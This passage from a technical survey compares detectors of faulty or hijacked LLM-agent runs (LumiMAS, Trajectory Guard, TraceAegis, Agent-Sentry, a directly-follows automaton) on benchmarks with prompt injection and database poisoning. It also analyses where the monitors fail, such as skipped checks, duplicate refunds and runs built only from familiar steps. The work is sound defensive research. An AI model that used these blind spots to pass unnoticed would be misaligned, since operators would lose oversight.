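*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026) keeps more of a run's structure by summarising each agent's part separately. It logs when the application and each agent start and finish, along with every LLM call, tool call and error. It records only events common to most multi-agent frameworks, and the team tested it on two, CrewAI and LangGraph.

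The team trained three autoencoders on good runs, with the reconstruction error as the anomaly score:

- The first uses 35 measurements per agent, such as duration, tokens, tool failures and consecutive repeated actions. An LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence one item at a time, takes in the agents' rows in order.
- The second does the same with embeddings of the text that the LLMs produced.
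- The third combines the compressed versions from the other two.

Each of the seven applications had more than 2,000 good runs. The validation and test sets had 200 runs each, half of them with failures. In two applications, the failures were hallucinated or biased answers that the LLMs produced themselves. In the other five, the team attacked the agents. Three attacks put malicious instructions in the user's request (direct injection), one put them on a web page that an agent visited (indirect injection), and one planted false information in a database. The table gives recall followed by the false positive rate, with GPT-4o mini as the agents' LLM.

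| Failure | Measurements | Text | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 64% / 13% | 63% / 20% | 65% / 12% |
| Bias | 63% / 46% | 67% / 44% | 65% / 33% |
| Direct injection (average of three) | 83% / 40% | 87% / 23% | 84% / 24% |
| Indirect injection | 97% / 9% | 91% / 9% | 94% / 6% |
| Poisoned database | 80% / 75% | 71% / 28% | 61% / 65% |

Solomon and colleagues emphasise the combined detector, which had an average accuracy of 75.0% and a false positive rate of 26.7% across the seven scenarios. It beat the other published methods and LLM judges they tried, but their own text detector did slightly better, averaging 77.1% and 24.5%. On the poisoned database, the combined detector flagged a larger share of the good runs than of the bad ones. Merging the measurements and the text before compressing them raised its accuracy there from 48% to 72%, but lowered it for hallucination and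 bias.

Even the average false positive rate is too high for most operators. If 1% of runs were faulty, about one alarm in 35 would be real. The threshold also depends on labels, because the team chose the one with the best F1 on a validation set that contained the same kinds of failure as the test set.

The experiment also gives some evidence on how many failures are visible in the sequence of events. LogBERT, one of the rival methods, learns only the order of the logged events. It classified 96% of runs correctly in the indirect injection test, where the malicious page led the agent to follow one link after another. For hallucination and bias, it was right only 51% of the time, no better than chance, because the agents went through the usual steps and produced a wrong answer.

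To reduce false alarms, the team passed flagged runs to an LLM that could overrule the detector, which cut the false positive rate by about 60% on average. For one direct injection attack, which planted misinformation, the combined detector's false positive rate fell from 27% to 7%, but its recall also fell from 90% to 75%. The LLM's prompt described each kind of failure in the test, so the filter might do less well on kinds the prompt doesn't describe.

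### When the operator changes the application

Operators regularly change the applications they monitor, and every good run afterwards may differ from the training data. Solomon and colleagues tested this on a trip planner with three agents. In one version they reworded an agent's description without changing its meaning, and in another they gave the agents a new tool for checking the weather. They did not retrain the detector for either version.

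| Trip planner | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 85.0% | 95% | 25% |
| One description reworded | 81.5% | 90% | 27% |
| Weather tool added | 55.5% | 100% | 89% |

The rewording made little difference, but after the team added the weather tool, the detector flagged almost nine good runs in ten. (The published precision in that row, 50.2%, is slightly inconsistent with the other figures, which imply about 53%.) The 100% recall means little, because a detector that flags nearly every run will catch nearly every fault.

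The paper does not report which measurements shifted. One possibility is that the framework adds a description of each tool to the agents' prompts. In that case, every LLM call would use more tokens, even in runs where no agent checked the weather.

Solomon and colleagues recommend retraining after such a change, but they report only the training time, not the retrained detector's false positive rate. Training the combined detector takes less than five minutes on a graphics card, or a little over an hour on an ordinary processor. Getting the data is harder, because the original training used about 2,000 good runs and an operator who has just changed the application has none from the new version. Until there are enough, somebody has to decide which of the new runs are good, and the old detector will flag most of them.

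It would take less data to keep the trained network and raise the threshold until most of the new good runs score below it. This would work only if faulty runs still score higher than good ones after the change. An AUROC for the changed application would have shown whether they do.

### Comparing a plan with its task

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) looks for agents' plans that do not suit the task or do not make sense as a sequence. The plans came from two public collections and are lists of either instructions, such as "Check roaming charges", or tool calls. To create faulty plans, Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into good ones. In one example, a customer's plan for changing phone contracts also included a search for new applications to download.

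Advani first tried standard detectors on embeddings. A language model turned each step of a plan into an embedding, and the average of these embeddings represented the whole plan. One of the detectors was a variational autoencoder, which compresses each input to a range of possible codes instead of a single one.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
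| One-class support vector machine | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Isolation forest | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Flagging every plan | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Trajectory Guard | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

The row for flagging every plan is calculated from the paper's test set of 1,000 good and 836 altered plans and does not appear in the paper. Compared with that row, the one-class support vector machine and the isolation forest were no better than random flagging. The variational autoencoder was more useful than an F1 of 0.69 suggests. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged only about 8% of the good plans and caught more than half of the altered ones.

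Advani blames the averaging. In a plan with ten steps, one wrong step contributes a tenth of the average and may not change it noticeably. The average also loses the order of the steps, as the counts for the refund agent did. Run U has the same average as variant 2, so paying before the policy check looks the same as paying after it.

Trajectory Guard instead uses a recurrent network that processes the steps in order and compresses the plan to 128 numbers. A second network turns the task into another 128. Training on 5,752 good plans minimises

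loss = contrastive loss + 0.5 × reconstruction loss

The reconstruction loss is the same as in an ordinary autoencoder. The contrastive loss compares distances between tasks and plans:

contrastive loss = max(0, d(task, its own plan) − d(task, another task's plan) + 1)

The contrastive loss is 0 when the task is closer to its own plan than to the other plan by at least 1. On the validation set, F1 was 0.82 with the contrastive loss alone, 0.75 with the reconstruction loss alone, and 0.92 with both. Advani used the altered plans only to choose settings and the threshold and to test the model, not to train the network.

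The contrastive loss treats a plan for one task as wrong for another. This is reasonable for an assistant that handles many different tasks, but makes little sense for the refund agent, because every customer's request calls for much the same plan. Training would push the network to separate a request from plans that suit it.

### Artificial and real faults

Every altered plan in Advani's test has extra steps, so a network could partly succeed by learning that longer plans are suspicious. Adding harmless steps to some good plans would have helped control for this. Run F has the opposite fault because it leaves out the policy check, and inserting wrong steps never produces an omission. Advani acknowledges that relying on faults made up by GPT-5 risks circularity.

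For this reason, Advani also tested the model on real failures. It caught 86% of 3,802 anomalous runs from RAS-Eval, a security benchmark, and 92% of 184 failed runs from Who&When, a collection of multi-agent failures. Neither set contained any good runs, so the false positive rate could not be measured. The runs also came from systems that the model had never seen, and it might have flagged good runs from those systems just as often. LumiMAS had a recall of 100% on the trip planner with the new weather tool for that reason.

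Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, made artificial faults more realistic by altering one step of a good run and having an LLM continue from there, so that later steps followed from the mistake. They created 31,742 faulty runs this way, including runs in which the agent failed the task, looped needlessly or carried on after the task was done. People who reviewed 500 samples agreed with the assigned kind of fault 96.2% of the time. This is good evidence that the runs contain genuine faults, but it doesn't show that agents commit them in these forms or proportions in practice.

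Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned a small LLM on the labelled runs. It reached an average F1 of 81.8% over the good and faulty classes, compared with 70.4% for the same LLM without fine-tuning. A version trained without runs from robot-like household tasks did almost as well on those tasks as one trained with them (83.1% against 83.8%). The ability to detect faults therefore carried over to new tasks, but the same procedure had created the faults in both sets of tasks. The LLM wrote the later steps of the faulty runs but not those of the good ones, so the detector may have relied on the LLM's style.

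MAADBench avoids planted faults. Its agents solve invented escape rooms, in which each action is a small problem with a known answer, such as a calculation or the choice of the next puzzle. A program can therefore label every action as right or wrong, and the mistakes are ones that the LLMs made themselves. Ma and colleagues tested 25 detectors on 17,180 actions, about a fifth of which were wrong. These are the best AUROCs for each amount of labelling:

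| Labels available | Best AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.60 |
| Normal actions only | 0.70 |
| 5% of the anomalies | 0.80 |
| All | 0.88 |

The gap between training on normal actions and training on every label is much wider here than the gap between SVDD and XGBoost on the stock market assistant. The figures are not directly comparable, since Ma and colleagues score single actions and use a different measure, but the difference in how the two papers labelled failures probably matters more. Pathak and colleagues defined most failures by the path, which the path features measure directly. Ma and colleagues defined them by whether the answer was right, and a wrong answer can take the same time and number of tokens as a right one.

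Planning mistakes, where an agent chose the wrong puzzle to work on next, were the hardest to detect. The average AUROC for these mistakes across all the methods was 0.51, practically chance. Detectors that didn't use labelled failures were also often worse at finding mistakes that caused a puzzle to fail than mistakes that did no harm.

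## TraceAegis: learning the structure and conditions of normal tool use

TraceAegis, a detector from October 2025, learns short chains of tool calls from runs believed to be good, along with the conditions under which each chain is normal. It keeps the order of a run's steps and the data passed between them, whereas a summary of the whole run discards most of both. It is a one-class detector that uses an LLM for part of the learning and part of the checking.

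TraceAegis needs only a gateway's log of tool calls, with their arguments and responses, and not the agent's prompts or reasoning. According to the paper, companies commonly collect such logs. The drawback is that the log contains only the parts of the user's request that the agent passes to a tool. If a customer asks to return a lamp but the agent looks up and refunds the same customer's chair, every call may look normal.

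### Levels and interchangeable tools

TraceAegis first gives each tool a level equal to the earliest position, counting from 0, at which the tool occurs in any logged run. It then lowers the levels until, in every logged run, the level never falls from one call to the next and never rises by more than one. Tools on a higher level depend on those below them, and tools on the same level are treated as interchangeable.

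Suppose that all five activities of the refund agent are tool calls that pass through a gateway. The ten logged runs give these levels:

| Tool | Earliest position | Final level |
|---|---|---|
| read | 0 | 0 |
| lookup | 1 | 1 |
| policy | 1 | 1 |
| refund | 3 | 2 |
| reply | 3 | 2 |

The lookup and the policy check each come first in some run, so they must be on the same level. The refund and the reply drop to level 2 because each directly follows a check in some run.

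### Execution units

TraceAegis then cuts each run into execution units. Where several calls in a row are on the same level, each unit keeps only one of them, and the method forms every possible combination. Variant 1 has two calls on level 1 and two on level 2, so it produces four units:

- read, lookup, refund
- read, lookup, reply
- read, policy, refund
- read, policy, reply

The other two variants add no new ones.

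In one of the developers' test scenarios, for example, a clinic's agent turns a patient's symptoms into keywords, calls a tool that recommends departments, and fetches a checklist from each recommended department. There are 18 department servers, so the agent could fetch checklists from 262,143 combinations of departments. If the departments are all on one level, 18 units cover every combination, and the log has to contain only one example of each unit rather than of each combination.

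The log still has to contain evidence that the departments are interchangeable. If the dermatology checklist always came after another department's, dermatology would end up one level higher. A visit for only a rash would then produce a new unit and a false alarm.

### Monotonicity and faulty runs

The developers describe a property called monotonicity, meaning that relations found in part of the data persist as more is added. For interchangeable tools, this follows from the rule that levels never fall within a logged run. If the lookup comes before the policy check in one logged run and after it in another, the two tools must share a level, and no later run can remove that requirement. An operator can therefore start with a partial log and add to it without losing these relations.

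Dependencies do not have the same protection. With only the nine runs of variants 1 and 2, the policy check would be one level above the lookup, but the single run of variant 3 puts them on the same level.

A faulty run has an equally lasting effect. Suppose one run in the log refunds the payment before checking the policy. The lookup, the policy check and the refund then all move to level 1, and the detector accepts refunds made before the policy check. As with the basic inductive miner, it makes no difference how often each order occurs, so adding good runs would not undo this. The operator would have to find the faulty run, delete it and relearn the levels.

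### From single runs to conditions

The levels describe only the order of the tools. To learn which data normally go with each unit, TraceAegis has an LLM write a rule for each occurrence of that unit. In the developers' example, an agent records knee pain and then suggests an orthopaedic specialist, so the rule is "knee pain → orthopaedics". Another run with the same tools gives "arm pain → orthopaedics", and the LLM merges the two rules into "knee pain or arm pain → orthopaedics".

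The merging prompt instructs the LLM to keep conditions that appear in most examples and drop outliers. This gives the conditions some protection against faulty runs, which the levels lack, but it can also remove a rare but legitimate reason for an action. Applied literally, this instruction would remove both knee pain and arm pain, since each appears in only half of the examples. The result depends on how the LLM applies it.

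An LLM also compares new runs with the rules. It goes through the tools in order and looks for items with similar meanings, so "chest discomfort" matches "chest pain". One similar pair of items per tool is enough, and extra or missing items do not count against the run. This tolerance helps with new cases, since elbow pain can match arm pain. However, a run for a patient with both arm pain and chest pain would also satisfy the orthopaedics rule, even if the agent never consulted cardiology.

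The merging step handles each tool's conditions separately, so it is poorly suited to relations between tools, such as the requirement that a refund equal the price paid. A 500-euro refund for a 50-euro order could pass as normal if the log contains other refunds of about 500 euros.

### Two steps to a verdict

TraceAegis cuts a new run into units and checks whether each one has appeared before. If any unit is new, it flags the run. If all of them are known, it checks their conditions and flags the run if these do not hold. Applying the first step by hand to several refund runs gives:

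| New run | Levels | Result of the first step |
|---|---|---|
| Run U: read, policy, lookup, reply | 0, 1, 1, 2 | passes |
| Run F: read, lookup, refund, reply | 0, 1, 2, 2 | passes |
| Lookup retried twice, then policy and reply | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 | passes |
| Policy check after the refund | 0, 1, 2, 1, 2 | flagged: level falls |
| Refund without any check | 0, 2, 2 | flagged: new units |

Run U, the legitimate unseen sequence, splits into (read, policy, reply) and (read, lookup, reply). Both units are in the log, so the new combination passes the first step. If the agent declined because the customer had missed the return deadline, as in the logged runs of variant 2, the conditions checked in the second step hold and the detector accepts the run. If the agent declined for a reason not in the log, such as the item being made to order, the LLM has to decide whether that reason is similar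 enough to the logged ones, and it may raise a false alarm.

The first step flags a run that contains a new unit, before the conditions are checked. This happens even when the agent acts sensibly, for example by using a tool it has never used before to pass a difficult request to a human colleague.

The retries also pass, although they scored worse than run F under token replay, alignments and the distance from a sphere. But repeating a known step never adds a new unit, so an agent that pays the same refund twice also passes the first step.

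Run F passes the first step because both of its units occur in good runs. It will probably pass the second step too, because the rule that could expose a forbidden refund belongs to the unit (read, policy, refund). The agent skipped the policy check, so run F does not contain that unit, and neither step looks for missing units.

The problem arises because a unit contains only one of several interchangeable tools. This suits the clinic, where a patient may need any selection of departments. The refund agent needs both checks, in either order, but its units would look the same if either check were enough. The inductive miner distinguishes these cases because it has separate patterns for parallel steps and choices. TraceAegis would flag both U and F if variant 3 were missing from the log, but both pass the first step when it is included. A further rule could require units that always occur together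 in the log to appear together in new runs. This would catch run F, but it could also reject new selections of departments at the clinic.

### Conditions that need other evidence

*MINES* (Zhang, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) describes a close parallel to the double refund, an attack on an open-source web application for booking tickets in which a customer receives the same refund twice. An earlier detector had learned from normal logs that a query for the same order must come before a refund. Both refunds satisfied this rule. But a refund is legitimate only if the order's status in the database is "paid", and the log did not record that status.

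MINES gives an LLM the definitions of the application's functions and database tables, and the LLM proposes conditions that connect them. MINES then discards every condition that a normal run violates and turns the rest into Python code. Zhang and colleagues report more than 14% higher recall than three other detectors, with almost no false positives. MINES needs the database's history, which a gateway between an agent and its tools does not provide.

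Other conditions depend on where a value came from. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, the account number may be correct even though the detector has never seen it before. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) records whether each argument came from the user, a trusted tool or an untrusted one. It uses a classifier for the clear cases and resolves some of the others with a list of known values from trusted sources. The rest go to an LLM, which is also given the user's request.

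In tests on seven agents, this system allowed 96.4% of good runs and blocked 96.8% of attacks, and only 3.1% of its decisions needed the LLM. It did less well on the coding and shopping agents, which often have good reasons to use values from untrusted sources. Unlike TraceAegis, it learns from labelled attacks, and the agent has to report the source of each value, so the operator must be able to change the agent's prompt.

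### Results in two scenarios

TraceAegis describes two agents built for the study, the clinic agent and one that submits purchase requests for a car manufacturer. The dataset contains 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones generated for each agent. Half of the abnormal runs had a sequence of calls that should not occur. The other half had a familiar sequence with mismatched data, such as a psychiatric referral for back pain.

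The TraceAegis paper compares the method with five LLMs that judged the runs directly, and uses the same five LLMs inside TraceAegis. The table gives recall followed by the false positive rate. The false positive rates are calculated from the published precision and recall, assuming each test had 300 good and 300 abnormal runs. This assumption fits nearly all of the published accuracy figures.

| LLM | Clinic: LLM alone | Clinic: TraceAegis | Purchasing: LLM alone | Purchasing: TraceAegis |
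|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78% / 5% | 96% / 3% | 76% / 4% | 93% / 7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78% / 2% | 97% / 8% | 49% / 2% | 93% / 6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 82% / 12% | 97% / 9% | 75% / 3% | 93% / 12% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58% / 16% | 94% / 16% | 39% / 5% | 86% / 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76% / 52% | 93% / 36% | 35% / 1% | 71% / 22% |

TraceAegis caught more abnormal runs with every LLM, but in five of the ten comparisons it also flagged more good runs. The extra false alarms matter when faults are rare. If 1% of the clinic's runs were faulty and these rates held, about 28% of the alarms from GPT-OSS alone would be real, compared with 11% of those from TraceAegis with the same LLM. With DeepSeek, about 23% of TraceAegis's alarms would be real at the clinic and 12% in purchasing.

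In purchasing, TraceAegis caught all 150 abnormal sequences with every LLM. When runs had familiar sequences but data that did not match, TraceAegis caught 64 of 150 with Gemma and 130 with DeepSeek. The comparison did not include any older method, such as sliding windows or a discovered process model. A plain list of known sequences would have been a useful baseline for the abnormal sequences.

The developers also removed each of the two main components in turn and repeated the clinic test. The table shows F1 and the false positive rate, calculated as before.

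| Version | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.948 / 8% | 0.965 / 3% |
| Without conditions | 0.892 / 14% | 0.908 / 10% |
| Without levels and units | 0.499 / 74% | 0.756 / 49% |

Without the units, the LLM merged visits to different departments into one confused rule, which explains much of the drop in performance. It is harder to understand why false positives rose without the conditions, since each condition is an additional reason to flag a run and removing them should reduce alarms. The reduced version must have decided some runs in another way, perhaps by leaving more of the judgement to the LLM. The experiment shows that the full system works better, but it doesn't isolate what the conditions contribute.

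### From written scenarios to live use

Both agents follow workflows that the developers designed, and good runs were defined as those with a valid request and the expected response from every tool. The good runs therefore leave out much of the variation in live runs, such as tool timeouts, unclear requests and sensible detours. The two kinds of abnormal run also match the two things that TraceAegis checks, which is a fair way to test whether its parts work but cannot show how many real failures are of either kind.

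The good runs probably contained few new units. With Gemini, TraceAegis flagged only about 3 of the 300 good purchasing runs. If the first step works the same way with every LLM, at most those 3 had a unit missing from the training data. The low false positive rate is therefore weak evidence that TraceAegis would rarely flag good runs from agents that regularly find new ways to work. The developers do not report a separate rate for good runs with unseen sequences.

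Some abnormal runs may also have been identifiable by their length. At the clinic, good runs averaged 4.67 calls, runs with abnormal sequences 3.41, and runs with familiar sequences but mismatched data 6.63. These averages do not show how much the groups overlap, but a detector that used only run length would have been a useful control.

A test at a technology company came closer to live use. An internal team planted 140 anomalies in the path of runs by an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities, and TraceAegis detected 132 of them, or 94.3%. In one case the agent wrote its report before it had verified its findings, an error of order that the levels should expose. The developers report the 94.3% as accuracy, but it is recall, and they give no false positive rate. Because the team planted the anomalies in a sandbox, the result does not show how well TraceAegis would detect faults that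 arise by accident.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations of such detectors. They note that about half of the test runs for TraceAegis were abnormal, and that its developers tested neither a change in conditions nor data from a second benchmark. They then ran such tests on other detectors, most of which had learned from labelled attacks. When they hid all tool names from a simple classifier, its false positive rate rose from 19% to 66%. The five detectors trained on one benchmark did no better than chance on another (AUROC 0.47 to 0.52).

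These figures do not apply directly to TraceAegis, but it also has trouble with new tools. It will flag every run that uses a new tool until it has learned from good runs with that tool.

One monitor did work on the second benchmark, with an AUROC of 0.93. It is an LLM that reads the user's request and the agent's actions, and judges whether each action serves the request. Abbasi and colleagues caution that they cannot tell from their experiment why it succeeded, and that its developers had already evaluated its prompt on that benchmark. Still, the result is a reason for operators to record the user's request where they can. However, if the monitor used an open-weight LLM and attacks occurred in 2% of runs, only about one in ten of its alarms would indicate real attacks.

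## Twelve public sets of agent traces: a small automaton of normal steps

TraceAegis relies on an LLM to write and check its conditions, whereas a method from Cho and colleagues uses only the names and order of the activities. It condenses all the runs in a log into one finite automaton, which changes state with each new activity. They built an automaton for each of twelve public collections of agent traces, covering tasks from coding to customer service. In the cases they timed, building one took at most 110 milliseconds and replaying a run took about a hundredth of a millisecond, so the method is easily fast enough to check an agent as it runs.

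### From a prefix tree to an automaton

The construction starts with a prefix tree, which has a node for every different beginning of a run. In the refund log, all ten runs start with "read". The tree then splits, because nine runs continue with the lookup and one, variant 3, with the policy check. The branch with nine runs splits again where the agent either pays or declines. Including the starting point, the tree has 11 nodes.

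The second step merges all nodes reached by the same activity. The tree has two lookup nodes, one for runs in which the agent has not yet checked the policy and one for variant 3, in which it has. These become a single "lookup" state. Exactly one activity leads to each node except the starting point, so the result always has one state per activity plus a start state. The refund agent's automaton has six states. Its transitions are the pairs in the directly-follows relation, plus one from the start state to "read". Cho and colleagues call this a directly-follows automaton.

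Finally, the method removes every transition that occurs only once in the whole log, unless it is the only way out of its state. According to *An Entropic Relevance Measure for Stochastic Conformance Checking in Process Mining* (2020), analysts often remove infrequent activities and pairs because the directly-follows graphs of industrial logs are very large.

In an online article from June 2026, Cho and colleagues described the merging step as producing the smallest automaton that can reproduce the logged behaviour, and in a conference abstract they called the automaton "provably minimal". In the August version of the paper, they drop this claim and explain that the result is not the minimal automaton for the logged sequences. The difference affects new runs, because an automaton that accepted only the logged runs and their beginnings would reject every new sequence, including run U. Merging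 by the last activity allows some new sequences, on the assumption that only the latest step determines what may come next. Gold's result implies that some decision of this kind has to be made in advance.

### Fitness and surprise

Cho and colleagues define the fitness of a run as the share of its steps that the automaton can follow:

fitness = (activities consumed) / (length of the trace)

They also measure how unlikely each step is. If C(q, a) is the number of times activity a follows state q in the training runs, and there are |A| activities in total, the estimated probability of a step is

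P(a | q) = (C(q, a) + 1) / (total count of steps from q + |A|)

Adding 1 is called add-one smoothing, and it gives steps that never occurred a small probability instead of zero. A run's surprise score is the average of −log₂ P over its steps, in bits. A step with a probability of one half contributes 1 bit, and each further halving adds another bit.

Before the removal of rare transitions, the refund runs F and U have these scores:

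| Step | Run F | Probability | Bits | Run U | Probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read | 11/15 | 0.45 | read | 11/15 | 0.45 |
| 2 | lookup | 10/15 | 0.58 | policy | 2/15 | 2.91 |
| 3 | refund | 2/15 | 2.91 | lookup | 2/15 | 2.91 |
| 4 | reply | 8/12 | 0.58 | reply | 1/15 | 3.91 |
| Mean | | | 1.13 | | | 2.54 |

Run F, which skips the policy check, has a fitness of 1 because each of its adjacent pairs occurs somewhere in the log. The legitimate run U has a fitness of only 3/4 because no logged run has a reply directly after a lookup. The surprise scores also rank the runs in the wrong order. Variant 1, the most common normal run, scores 0.66 and variant 2 scores 0.88, so F looks only slightly unusual. The harmless variant 3 scores 1.95, so any threshold low enough to catch F also flags variant 3 and U.

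Removing the rare transitions deletes the three pairs that occur only in variant 3. Run F now gets stuck at the refund, with a fitness of 2/4, and run U gets stuck at the policy check, with 1/4. These figures assume that the replay stops at the first missing transition. If it skips the step and continues from the same state, both runs get 2/4. Either way, the operator gets an alarm for F only by also flagging U.

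### One more state would be enough

The automaton has the same weakness as Burattin's table of pairs because its state records only the last activity. The Petri net's tokens, by contrast, record whether each check has happened. Merging the automaton's two lookup nodes lets every run, including F, go from lookup to refund, a step that only variant 3 took.

Finite automata in general do not have this weakness. The following seven states are enough to accept exactly the same complete sequences as the Petri net:

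- start
- message read
- only the order looked up
- only the policy checked
- both checks done
- refund paid
- reply sent

This automaton has only one more state than the one from Cho and colleagues' method, but its states represent what the agent has done so far rather than what it did last.

The inductive miner finds the right model from the same counts of adjacent pairs because it treats the two checks as parallel. A directly-follows graph draws an arrow in each direction between them, unlike a graph of causal dependence, as *Improving Heuristic-based Process Discovery Methods by Detecting Optimal Dependency Graphs* (2022) points out. The two arrows form a loop, so before rare transitions are removed, the automaton also accepts an agent that alternates between the two checks a hundred times.

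Including the last two activities in the state would not solve the problem, because U and F would each contain one step that never occurred in the log, as they did with sliding windows of length three. In Cho and colleagues' experiments, calculating the surprise features from two activities instead of one lowered the average AUROC for predicting failure by 0.021.

*PrefixGuard* (2026) describes another merging method, which merges two nodes only if similar shares of the runs that reach them fail soon afterwards, and if the same next event leads to similar risks from both. With enough runs like F labelled as failures, this could keep the two lookup nodes separate, because a refund is a fault after one but fine after the other. However, the operator doesn't have the failure labels this method needs.

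### How well the automata fit new runs

Cho and colleagues built each automaton from 80% of the runs in a collection and replayed the remaining 20%. They used only part of the data from some of the largest sources, such as 2,000 of the 80,036 available SWE-agent runs.

| Collection | Kind of task | Runs | Activities | Fitness on held-out runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | coding | 500 | 9 | 1.000 |
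| SWE-agent | coding | 2,000 | 24 | 0.999 |
| WebArena | websites | 8,337 | 24 | 1.000 |
| Mind2Web | websites (demonstrations) | 500 | 7 | 1.000 |
| AgentNet | desktop programs | 5,000 | 24 | 1.000 |
| OSWorld | desktop programs | 2,166 | 26 | 0.997 |
| GUI-Odyssey | mobile apps | 7,735 | 6 | 1.000 |
| Who&When | multi-agent teamwork | 184 | 8 | 1.000 |
| tau2-bench airline | customer service | 800 | 17 | 1.000 |
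| tau2-bench retail | customer service | 1,824 | 18 | 1.000 |
| tau2-bench telecom | customer service | 1,824 | 42 | 1.000 |
| ATBench | safety tests | 1,000 | 14 | 1.000 |

The automata have between 7 and 43 states, always one more than the number of activities. Cho and colleagues emphasise how compact this is, but it reflects how they named the activities more than how regularly the agents behaved. They also report up to 3,036 times fewer states than RPNI, an older algorithm that needs examples of invalid sequences to merge states safely and keeps most of the prefix tree without them. Alergia, which learns from valid sequences alone, produces automata that are between the same size and six times as large. The June article also reports similar state counts from three methods, but the team had set the number of states in one of them, a hidden Markov model, to match.

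Better evidence that agents behave regularly comes from SWE-agent, where the average uncertainty about the next activity is 2.16 bits without context, 1.06 bits given the previous activity, and 0.80 bits given the previous two. The previous activity therefore provides much of the information useful for predicting the next one, but the activity before it also helps.

The fitness figures are encouraging for legitimate sequences that the automaton has not seen. In the SWE-agent collection, 82% of the runs follow a path that no other run shares. By the Good-Turing estimate, the next run has about an 82% chance of following a new path, so a list of known paths would raise an alarm for most runs. The automaton can follow nearly all of them because it requires only that each pair of consecutive steps be familiar, not the order of the whole run.

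High fitness is easy to achieve, though. An automaton with a single state that allows every activity at any time would have a perfect score, and EDSM, another of the older algorithms, produced such an automaton. Fitness was also 1.000 when Cho and colleagues reduced the SWE-agent log to two activity names, based only on who sent each message.

Average fitness also does not show how many runs would raise an alarm. The SWE-agent test runs average about 56 steps. If the replay skips unknown steps, each one lowers a run's fitness by about 0.018, so an average fitness of 0.999 could mean that about 6% of the runs contain an unknown step. Cho and colleagues do not report the false positive rate an operator would need, which is the share of good runs their automata reject.

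### Shuffled and altered runs

The team shuffled the activities in real runs to check that the automata do not accept everything. On the eight real collections with outcome labels, the automata rejected at least 99.9% of the shuffled runs and every random sequence. A run is rejected if its fitness is below 1, so a single unfamiliar pair is enough to reject it.

Shuffling a long conversation almost always breaks the rules for taking turns. In the airline collection, for example, only a customer message can follow a message from the agent to the customer. If the shuffle puts a tool call there instead, the automaton rejects the run. This is a real constraint, but few agents would break it by mistake.

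Smaller alterations are a harder test. The table gives the percentage of altered runs that the automata rejected after a change to one activity or a swap of two neighbouring ones.

| | Replace | Insert | Swap | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 81 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| SWE-agent | 87 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| WebArena | 100 | 96 | 100 | 84 |
| AgentNet | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| tau2-bench airline | 78 | 90 | 93 | 77 |
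| tau2-bench retail | 79 | 92 | 95 | 80 |
| tau2-bench telecom | 77 | 96 | 93 | 61 |

The automata missed deletions most often on the customer-service collections, where they accepted between 20% and 39% of the shortened runs. The agents in these collections are the most similar to the refund agent, and a skipped policy check is a deletion. Accepting a shortened run is sometimes correct, because deleting an unnecessary second lookup leaves a good run. The experiment does not separate such cases from deletions that matter.

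Cho and colleagues acknowledge that a run made only of familiar pairs can pass even if someone designed it to cause harm. They add that naming the activities requires knowledge of each application, and that for agents with many more possible actions, the automata would be less compact and their estimates less reliable.

### How many runs cover the transitions

An automaton can only contain transitions that appear in the log. Cho and colleagues calculate how many runs it takes to see all of them. If a transition occurs in a share p of runs, the chance that N independent runs all lack it is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−Np). With r transitions, each of which occurs in at least a share p_min of runs, the chance that any of them is missing is at most r × e^(−N p_min). To keep this below δ, the log needs

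N ≥ (1 / p_min) × ln(r / δ)

The SWE-agent automaton has 51 transitions. If each occurs in at least 1% of runs and the operator accepts a 5% chance of missing at least one, the bound is 100 × ln(51/0.05), or about 693 runs. Fournier and colleagues' formula gives 299 runs for a single branch that occurs equally often, so covering all 51 transitions takes a little more than twice as many runs.

For the refund agent, U adds a tenth transition, from the lookup to the reply, which should occur in about 3% of runs. The bound is then (1/0.03) × ln(10/0.05), or about 177 runs.

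The proof counts a transition as covered once it has appeared, but the last step of the construction removes transitions that appear only once. For SWE-agent, seeing every transition in at least two runs with the same probability would take about 920 runs instead of 693. The bound also requires p_min, which an operator cannot read off the log because the rarest transitions are the most likely to be missing from it.

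The SWE-agent automaton reached a fitness of 0.99 after 240 runs, but rare commands kept adding new states until about 1,200 runs. More data also makes the filter less likely to remove faulty transitions. If the refund agent occasionally skips the policy check, a larger log will contain this more than once, and the filter will no longer remove it.

### One automaton for four LLMs

The tau2-bench collections contain runs of the same tasks by four LLMs: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cho and colleagues found that one automaton built from the runs of all four has a fitness of 1.000 on the runs of each. They conclude that the tools, prompts and tasks shape the structure of the runs more than the LLM does, and that one automaton can monitor an application that uses several LLMs.

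This is a weak test of transfer because each LLM contributed to the training data. Building the automaton from one LLM's runs and replaying those of another is more informative. This gave an average fitness of 0.962 for the airline, 0.972 for the shop and 0.990 for the telecom company.

These figures support the idea that the LLMs mostly make the same moves, but switching from one LLM to another could still cause false alarms. An airline run has about 25 steps, so if the replay skips unknown steps, a fitness of 0.962 means almost one unknown step per run on average. A detector that flags any unknown step could then raise an alarm for many good runs. Cho and colleagues tested transfer only on tau2-bench, where the four LLMs had the same tools, and they leave other kinds of agent to future work.

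### Comparison with process mining

Cho and colleagues ran three standard process-mining algorithms with default settings on ten of the collections:

| Algorithm | Fitness | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha miner | 0.05–0.63 | 0.00–0.33 |
| Heuristics miner | 0.95–1.00 | 0.20–0.80 |
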